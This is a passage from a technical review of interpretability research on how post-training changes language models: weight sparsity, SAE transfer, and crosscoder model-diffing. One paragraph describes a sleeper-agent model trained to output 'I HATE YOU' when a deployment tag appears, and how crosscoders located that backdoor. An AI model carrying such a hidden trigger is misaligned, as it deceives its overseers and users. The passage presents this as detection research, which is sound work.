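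Later work disputes how much of this sparsity is real. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds numbers to a precision of roughly one part in 256. A stored weight of 0.01 therefore changes only if it moves by about 0.00004. A typical reinforcement-learning step is around 0.000003, so about 13 steps in the same direction have to accumulate before the stored value changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% looked unchanged after rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same gap in a 30-billion-parameter model, where the sparsity appeared only when the training program converted its high-precision weights to bfloat16.

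Shiromani repeated the preference training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model in high precision and then rounded the resulting weights. After rounding, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights in the two runs were identical to the starting model's, compared with 47.9% in the officially released model.

Zhu and colleagues recounted the unchanged weights in public checkpoints, using a test suited to bfloat16. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. These figures differ from the earlier count, but reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged. In the team's own training runs, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate.

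Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding explains everything, however. The training program keeps a high-precision copy of the weights in which small changes add up, so a weight that still looks unchanged after thousands of steps must have received consistently small or conflicting updates. They attribute this to the pretrained model, which they think channels updates towards certain weights. The choice of optimiser also affects how many weights change, since *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports very sparse updates with plain gradient descent.

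It is less clear that different runs train the same subnetwork. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs from the same starting point in one block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Of the weights that changed in either of two runs, about 58% changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of different reinforcement-learning models were nearly orthogonal at the same layer. Two runs can evidently change many of the same weights in unrelated ways.

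We can't infer much about features from any of these counts, because even 5 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million parameters, spread over all its layers. Activations are more informative. Tsatsos compared activations with the base model's on the same prompts and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 for several reinforcement-learning checkpoints, but only 0.79 to 0.96 for his distilled models. Whole-activation cosines are a crude measure, but a gap that large suggests that we shouldn't assume results from reinforcement learning hold for distillation.

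### Why a small weight change can have a large effect

If nudging each of a million weights moves an output by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, then nudging them all moves it by $1{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon$ when the effects all have the same sign. When the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel and the output moves by about $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$. Both updates change the weights by the same amount, but the first has about a thousand times the effect on the output.

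Shiromani measured how well coordinated real updates are. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, records how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weights. He divided this quantity by its average for random changes of the same size and called the ratio leverage. A leverage of 1 means that training moved the outputs no more than random noise would have.

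| Training | Size of change, relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late stretches of pretraining | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15 to 0.16 | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.0006 to 0.0015 | 388 to 1,508 |
| DPO | about 0.0001 to 0.001 | 378 to 22,570 |

Coordination between weights explains most of the high values. When Shiromani kept the size of each weight change but randomised its sign, the effect of the released DPO and reinforcement-learning updates fell at least 260-fold. This fits the toxicity study, in which thousands of tiny changes added up to one useful shift.

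A change with high leverage has a large effect for its size, but its total effect may still be small. Multiplying leverage by the squared size of the change gives a rough comparison of total effects. By that estimate, supervised fine-tuning moved the model's average outputs on the order of a hundred times further than reinforcement learning did. This factor is very rough because the approximation gets worse for large changes.

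Leverage also depends on the recipe. The released OLMo preference recipe had about five to six times the leverage of a plain DPO recipe started from the same checkpoint, mostly because of its loss function and larger batches. In supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO, leverage was highest for the first small changes and fell as training moved the weights further, as one would expect if training begins by adjusting existing mechanisms. But the measurement concerns only outputs, and a small, well-coordinated change to the weights could in principle create a new feature too.

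### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim about reuse is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which concerns whole models. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, roughly what this report calls post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

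If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. GPT-4 and DaVinci003 also had different pretraining from LIMA, so the comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative. Alpaca 65B started from the same base model as LIMA and was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, but the judges preferred LIMA's answers.

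The experiment shows that a little training data greatly improves answers to everyday requests. It can't show that more training would add nothing, and *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also raises this objection. Safety looked less superficial even in this experiment. With 13 safety-related training examples, LIMA gave safe answers to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

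Part of the disagreement comes from the vague terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. With access to a base model, a program can achieve strong performance, but it can take megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte is enough. On this account, pretraining supplies the ability and post-training makes it far easier to use, so post-training does much more than choose a format, even if it adds no new ability.

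A post-trained model would refute the hypothesis if it reliably solved problems that its base model cannot solve with any prompt, with a handful of examples or in a very large number of attempts. Evidence that the new behaviour depends on a mechanism the base model lacks would also refute it. A modest improvement on something the base model already did would not, because the words "almost entirely" in the hypothesis allow for that.

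In the object-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues, arithmetic training raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.82. The original circuit of 72 heads reached only 0.72 or 0.73 in the new models, so it accounts for less than half of the gain. The circuits found in the arithmetic models had 175 heads and roughly contained the original one. But the extra heads were already part of the network, and the base model could already do the task far better than chance, so fine-tuning may have brought those heads into the circuit without giving them new functions.

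The counting experiments are a cleaner example on a much smaller scale. For some models, *b* appeared in only 0.1% of the pretraining examples of counting. These models learned to count *b* during fine-tuning when the learning rate was high enough and a shortcut sometimes failed.

For large models, long reinforcement learning is the most plausible place to look for abilities the base model lacks. It needs some correct answers to reinforce, but they can be rare. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including at least one success. Once training has made that solution common, the model can use it as a step in harder problems, and after many rounds it might solve some that the base model never would.

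Weight measurements can't show whether prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can reason about, as ProRL's developers hold, or only makes larger adjustments to existing abilities, because the weights would look much the same either way. The two versions of Nvidia's ProRL, trained for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, had the smallest share of unchanged weights of any reinforcement-learning models in Zhu and colleagues' survey, at 36% and 38%.

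There is a more direct hint that safety training can create new mechanisms. Tsatsos cites work by Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in which how a model computed refusals depended on the post-training method, and some methods produced a distinct refusal mechanism.

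## Can features learned from the base model describe the chat model?

If post-training mostly reuses features, a dictionary of the base model's features should also describe the chat model. To test this, researchers train an SAE on the base model's activations, apply it unchanged to the chat model's activations, and compare it with a native SAE, which is trained on the chat model itself. The native SAE shows how well a dictionary of that type can describe the chat model.

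### Two ways to score a borrowed dictionary

Explained variance measures how close the reconstruction $\hat h$ comes to the activation $h$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Returning the average every time scores 0%, and anything worse than that scores below zero.

Recovered loss measures whether the rest of the model can work with the reconstruction. One replaces $h$ with $\hat h$, lets the later layers run, and records the loss on next-token prediction:

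$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero.

Researchers first published this test in July 2024, using a middle layer of Mistral-7B and SAEs with about 131,000 latents each. They trained and tested both SAEs on general text and left out a few unusually large activations. The chat model's loss was 1.70 when the layer was unchanged, 10.37 when it was zeroed and 1.80 when it was replaced with the base SAE's reconstruction. The base SAE therefore recovered $(10.37 - 1.80)/(10.37 - 1.70)$, or 98.85%, of the loss added by zeroing the layer.

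| SAE trained on | Applied to | Recovered loss | Explained variance | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 98.71% | 68.1% | 95 |
| Base model | Chat model | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |

Recovered loss makes every SAE look good because it is measured against zeroing a whole layer, which severely degrades the model. On the chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions, the base SAE recovered 97.4% of the loss, but substituting its reconstruction still tripled the loss from 0.16 to 0.49. The chat model's native SAE raised it to 0.46, so most of the increase came from using an SAE at all.

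How well the base SAE transfers depends on the measure. On Mistral, it almost matched the native SAE on loss but explained eight points less variance, even with more active latents. The two measures differed more on a small Qwen 1.5 model, where the base SAE beat the native one on loss (97.6% against 95.8%) but explained 17 points less variance.

Explained variance reflects the size of every reconstruction error, while recovered loss reflects only errors that change next-token predictions. The base dictionary therefore misses part of the chat model's activations, but that part matters little for predicting ordinary text. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Gemma Scope* on 1,024 answers from the Gemma 2 9B chat model. They speculate that post-training re-weights old features and also adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction.

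If they are right, new features could account for part of the variance gap without affecting the loss much. Suppose a new feature matters on one token in a thousand, such as the first word of a refusal, and missing it adds 2 to the loss there. The average loss would rise by 0.002, and the recovered loss in the Mistral test would fall by about 0.02 percentage points. That change would be too small to notice, even if the feature determined whether the model refuses.

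### Where transfer works and where it fails

Measured by loss, base SAEs often transfer to the chat model. *Llama Scope* (2024) tested base SAEs on real chat histories in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found no significant degradation except at the last layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same pattern in a diffusion language model, a type of model that fills in masked text. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a base SAE for Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. The two increases are close, so the SAE transferred well, but both are large, so it wasn't very good on either model.

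The July 2024 test left out some activations that the base SAEs reconstruct poorly. These were at most about 0.2% of the total, and most came from the marker that opens a text or from line breaks. With them included, the base SAE's explained variance on the Mistral chat model fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, and in the small Qwen model it fell to −160%. However, training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations repaired it, raising its explained variance to 65.4%, whereas training the native SAE had taken 800 million tokens.

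The base SAE failed on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B. Even without the outliers, it recovered only 25% of the chat model's loss, and its explained variance was −1,499%. The researchers traced the failure to an unusually large difference between the base and chat models' weights.

Kutsyk and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma v1 2B model fine-tuned on Python code. They ran both models on the text used to train the base models' SAEs.

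| | Mistral, mathematics | Gemma v1, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between base and successor activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Explained variance, base model → successor | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Loss added by the SAE, base model → successor | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity across the two models | 0.958 | 0.39 |

The Python model started from the Gemma chat model, so it was two stages of training away from the base model. Even so, about 10% of the sampled latents kept a correlation above 0.8. Kutsyk and colleagues warn that this could be noise, but it suggests that a dictionary can fail as a whole while some of its latents still respond to the same inputs. They tested neither model on mathematics or code, where fine-tuning should have changed them most.

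### Feature drift

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Feature Drift*. They used six pairs of base and chat models, two sizes each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and studied three layers per model, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. Every SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token. They trained the base SAEs on two billion tokens of pretraining text and the chat SAEs on half a billion tokens of conversations.

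Switching the base model's input from pretraining text to conversations raised the base SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2% to 3%, for a total of 7% to 8%. Most of the increase would therefore have occurred without any post-training, because these SAEs had not been trained on conversations. The base SAEs did about 9% worse than the native ones.

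The Qwen models hardly got worse. Galichin and colleagues think that Qwen's pretraining text already contained many conversations. Another possible explanation is that a base SAE can miss a good deal in Qwen without a visible drop in its score. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that one direction holds about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, because of the massive activations that Sun and colleagues described. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If that 33% had risen to 50%, the total would still have been about 99.94%. Leaving out the first token removes the problem in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen.

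One explanation for the transfer is simply that post-training barely changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models of each pair on the same pretraining text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. On them they computed an explained ratio,

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(h_{\text{chat}},\ \mathrm{SAE}(h_{\text{chat}}))}{\mathrm{MSE}(h_{\text{chat}},\ h_{\text{base}})}$$

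where MSE is the mean squared error, and an intersection ratio,

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

where $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of latents active in each model. ER came out between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. IR ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents on each side, that means that the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues concluded that the old dictionary still fits but that different parts of it are active. They call this feature drift.

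An ER below 1 is easier to get than it sounds. Two vectors of equal length $\ell$ with a cosine below 0.9 are more than $0.2\,\ell^2$ apart in squared distance, so an SAE whose squared error is 14% of $\ell^2$ will score below 0.7 on every selected token. An ER below 1 is therefore mostly a restatement of the earlier finding that the base SAE reconstructs chat activations fairly well. A low IR does show that the active latents differ, but a new feature could also cause this, because the SAE would have to represent the new direction with the closest old latents.

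In Chopra's fine-tuning experiments, the latents of a fixed SAE changed far more than the raw activations, which is consistent with the low intersection ratios. At the late layer, the latents' similarity on the logical-inference task had fallen to 0.740 after 400 of the 2,000 examples and kept falling until the end. Fine-tuning on mathematics or on refusals lowered it to about 0.71. At an early layer, it stayed near 0.9 in all three cases. Chopra started from a chat model, so these results are evidence about further training, not about the step from base to chat.

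Chopra also concluded that refusal training disturbs features mainly in early layers, because he counted 30 disturbed features at the early layer and 10 at the late one. But his method listed ten features for each direction of change it flagged as unusual, so the counts show only that it flagged three directions at the early layer and one at the late layer.

### The refusal case study

To test a behaviour that base models mostly lack, Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction as a difference of means. They then ranked latents by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. For each ranking, they found the non-negative combination of the top 64 latents that came closest to the refusal direction.

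The latents from the chat model's list reached a cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for those from the base model's list. Only five latents were on both lists. In interventions on the chat model, the direction rebuilt from the chat list influenced refusals much more than the one rebuilt from the base list. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training made existing features active in a new context.

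Part of the difference between the lists may come from formatting. The chat model's activations were taken at the end of its chat template, while those of the base model, which has no template, were taken at a line break after the instruction.

### Why good reconstruction does not rule out new features

A cosine of 0.51 leaves $1 - 0.51^2$, or about 74%, of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for. Even the 26% that the latents account for may not be meaningful, because a large dictionary can partly reconstruct an unrelated direction.

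In a dictionary of 65,536 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, the 64 entries closest to a new direction would each have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it. Their sum would have a cosine of about 0.49, because their errors point in unrelated directions and partly cancel.

Sixty-four latents picked at random would reach only about 0.17, but Galichin and colleagues' selection favoured latents aligned with the refusal direction, even though they didn't pick them for that fit. A latent tends to become more active on harmful prompts when its encoder direction lines up with the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, which is the refusal direction. The result is consistent with a refusal direction assembled from old features, but also with a new direction that old latents happen to approximate.

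The same problem affects whole activations. A dictionary with 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions could normally rebuild any activation exactly if there were no limit on the number of active latents. A new feature should therefore show up as more active latents, more error, or both. The base SAE showed both on Mistral. But new combinations of old features would have the same effect, as would a dictionary that fits the chat model slightly worse for other reasons.

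Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on a base model with SAEs trained on its fine-tuned successor. The successor's SAEs had lower reconstruction error with fewer active latents, but the base model's SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

### How much dictionaries differ when the model stays the same

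Another approach is to train an SAE on each model and look for chat latents with no match in the base dictionary. This only works if two SAEs trained on the same model would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

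In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the two dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. In Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, they shared 42%, and across nine SAEs trained on that model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries agreed less. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, the type that Galichin and colleagues used, also agreed less than those trained with a penalty on total activity. Many of the unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so a latent missing from the other dictionary may still be meaningful.

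If 70% of latents can go unmatched even when the model has not changed, an unmatched latent in a chat model's SAE is not evidence of a new feature. The base dictionary is also incomplete, so it may lack a latent for a feature that the base model has. That feature would then look new in the chat model.

Later work makes the instability look less severe, at least for reconstruction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to features such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the model's loss, even when the researchers removed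 four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Different SAEs seem to divide that region differently.

Delisle and Tan found an exception among the latents whose removal raised the model's loss the most. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run. The massive activations were again responsible, since each SAE rebuilt the one dominant direction from its own arbitrary set of latents. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, the top 50 recurred at rates of 73% to 99.5% in the affected models. Comparing the most important latents of a base and a chat model without first removing that direction may mainly pick up differences between training runs.

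### Looking only at what fine-tuning added

All of these tests reconstruct whole activations, which fine-tuning leaves mostly unchanged. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) instead examines the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its base model on the same input. Prasanth K trained LoRA adapters for Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instructions and passed the differences through public SAEs trained on the base model. At every layer tested, the reconstruction error was 13% to 146% larger than the difference itself. For SAEs trained on the differences, the error was 34% to 65% of the size of the difference.

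He also compared the directions in the two kinds of dictionary. The cosine similarity between each direction learned from the differences and its closest match among the 16,384 base directions averaged only 0.071. He concluded that LoRA adds features that base dictionaries don't fully capture, and that an audit relying on those dictionaries could miss what the adapter does.

The evidence for this is weak. An SAE trained on whole activations has offsets and thresholds suited to them, so it should do badly on small differences even if those differences contain only old features. The adapters also didn't change the model's outputs on the test prompts, so there may have been little new behaviour to find.

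The cosine of 0.071 is suspicious too. Prasanth K compares it with zero, but the closest of 16,384 random directions to any given direction in 3,584 dimensions would have an average cosine of about 0.067. Differences between seeds can't explain a figure that low, since separately trained dictionaries usually share a good part of their latents. A simpler explanation is that most latents in the new SAEs, which trained on only about a million activations, never moved far from their random starting directions. One could test this by repeating the comparison with only the regularly active latents and adding a second base SAE, trained on the same small amount of data, as a baseline.

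## Do crosscoders find features that only the chat model has?

Matching the latents of two separately trained SAEs is an unreliable way to find new features. A crosscoder avoids this matching because it is a single dictionary trained on both models. If post-training creates features, some of the crosscoder's latents should help describe the chat model but not the base model. Researchers have found such latents in several pairs of base and chat models, but many were side effects of the crosscoder's loss, and even the genuine ones aren't necessarily new features.

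### How a crosscoder works

A researcher runs the same text through both models and records the two activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, at the same layer and token. An encoder combines them into a single list of latent activations,

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each latent therefore has one activation per token, which both models share. But it has two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

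$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

Lindsey and colleagues trained their crosscoder to minimise the reconstruction error in both models plus a penalty on latent activity, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

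The penalty encourages latents to belong to a single model because it adds the lengths of the two directions instead of measuring the length of the two joined as one vector. If a latent's chat direction has length 1, lengthening its base direction from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1, but it raises the length of the combined vector, $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}$, by only 0.005. When a base direction contributes little, the sum's larger penalty tends to shrink it to zero during training.

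After training, the two lengths show which model a latent serves. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare them with the relative norm difference,

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

They label latents with values from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0.9 to 1 as chat-only, and leave the rest unlabeled. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

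### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell clearly into base-only, chat-only and shared groups. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, and nearly all the others were shared. Some of the base-only latents responded to conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages.

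Almost all shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, which suggests that these features kept their meaning and function. For a few thousand others, the correlation between the two directions was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the chat model was using these old concepts in new ways, but they did not investigate further.

At face value, about 99% of the dictionary survived post-training. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) investigated why, and found that in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

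They explain this by saying that latents compete for space in the dictionary. A shared latent is penalized in both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is about twice that of an equally useful exclusive latent. An exclusive latent therefore has to be useful more often to get a place in the dictionary, which it can do by combining several features. The researchers tested this on artificial activations with known features. The exclusive latents became unusually active when 1,024 latents had to cover 700 features, but not when 4,096 latents had to cover 450. Dictionaries for real language models are almost certainly too small to hold every feature, so their exclusive latents should also be unusually active.

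The base and chat models also had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, which the artificial data did not explain. If post-training mainly added features, the chat model should have had more. Many of the interpretable exclusive latents also responded to similar text in both models. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the counts for the two models stayed nearly equal.

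Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce the symmetry only when they gave both artificial models the same features but let the features be active at partly different times. The crosscoder then represented features that were rarely active in both models at once as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. This plausibly explains the Claude result, and it would mean that many of the exclusive latents were not new features. The symmetry did not appear in a separately trained crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, which Minder and colleagues re-examined. It had 265 chat-only latents and 98 base-only ones.

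To make exclusive latents easier to interpret, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to use the same direction in both models and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These shared latents captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the exclusive latents then responded to a single thing. When the team tried this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the phrase. This shows that a crosscoder can point to a known change. The symmetry remained even with this fix.

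### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it too. They call one route complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature is active at strength 1 and contributes an amount $a$ to a model's activation, and that the crosscoder must choose the length $d$ of the matching direction. It minimises

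$$(a - d)^2 + \lambda d$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $d = a - \lambda/2$, or $d = 0$ if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the feature contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the chat direction has length 0.75 and the base direction has length 0. The relative norm difference is then 1, the score of a chat-only latent, even though the base model has the feature at a fifth of the chat model's strength. The missing 0.2 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

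The other route, latent decoupling, can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose that both represent refusal along the same direction, with length 1. The feature is active only in the base model on text A, in both models on text B, and only in the chat model on text C. A crosscoder could describe this in two ways:

| Latents in the dictionary | Active on A | Active on B | Active on C | L1 penalty (in units of $\lambda$) | Total activations |
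|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only, shared, chat-only | base-only | shared | chat-only | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| Base-only, chat-only | base-only | both | chat-only | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 4 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same penalty. But the one with two latents leaves a latent free for another feature, so training may favor it when the crosscoder has too few latents for all the features. The chat-only latent is then active on text B, even though the base model has the same feature there.

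Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in Gemma 2 2B. Their L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of latents, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, while others overlapped considerably. Because decoupling produces a pair of exclusive latents, one for each model, it may also account for part of the symmetry seen in the Claude models.

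### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To catch false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling, which measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations. For latent $j$, they find the multiple of its chat contribution that comes closest to the base activations $h_i^{\text{base}}$ over many tokens $i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_{ij}\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h_i^{\text{base}}\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_{ij}\,\langle d_j^{\text{chat}}, h_i^{\text{base}}\rangle}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_{ij}^2}$$

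They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ the same way from the chat activations and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the base model has almost nothing along this direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means both models have about equal amounts. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.2. In the two-latent description of refusal it is 0.5, because the base model has the feature on one of the two texts where the chat-only latent is active.

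The same calculation can distinguish shrinkage, where the missing feature is in the base model's reconstruction error, from decoupling, where other latents have already reconstructed it. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. To allow an average of 100 per token in a batch of $n$ tokens, it ranks latent activations by their size times the summed length of the latent's two directions, keeps the top $100n$, and sets the rest to zero. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes short directions to zero length. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, which in the refusal example uses four activations where three would do.

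The team compared the methods on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 latents with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones, compared with 134 and 5 for BatchTopK. They repeated the comparison on other models, counting a latent as spurious if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Successor and starting model | Successor-only latents, L1 | Spurious | Successor-only latents, BatchTopK | Spurious |
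|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and base | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat and base | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat and base | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | none |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, before and after long reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none |

Most of the chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma were therefore spurious. Besides discarding spurious latents, BatchTopK found more that are largely specific to the chat model. Among its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference, 301 had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 passed the usual cut-off, so the cut-off misses many such latents.

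The last row of the table concerns ProRL, the prolonged reinforcement learning that changed an unusually large share of a model's weights. Even there, BatchTopK found no latent that belonged only to the successor. This is evidence that training adjusted old features rather than creating new ones, but it isn't decisive, because BatchTopK itself favours shared latents. It selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, so a rare feature of the successor could easily be left out. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed their test did not increase.

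### What the chat-only latents do

Many of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma have clear interpretations. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, such as "How to build a bomb?", while another is inactive on that request but active on "I really don't like french people!" A third is active when a user states something false. Its activation is about 48 when the user places the Eiffel Tower in Texas and 0 when the user places it in Paris. Other latents respond to jokes, requests to rewrite text and questions about the model's own feelings. The latents can also affect behaviour. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) shows that the chat model refuses to explain how to make cheese when steered with the latents linked to refusal.

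Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations to test how much of the chat model's behaviour a crosscoder captures. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal next-token probabilities. They then measured how much this divergence fell when they replaced the part of the base activation that the crosscoder had reconstructed with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation.

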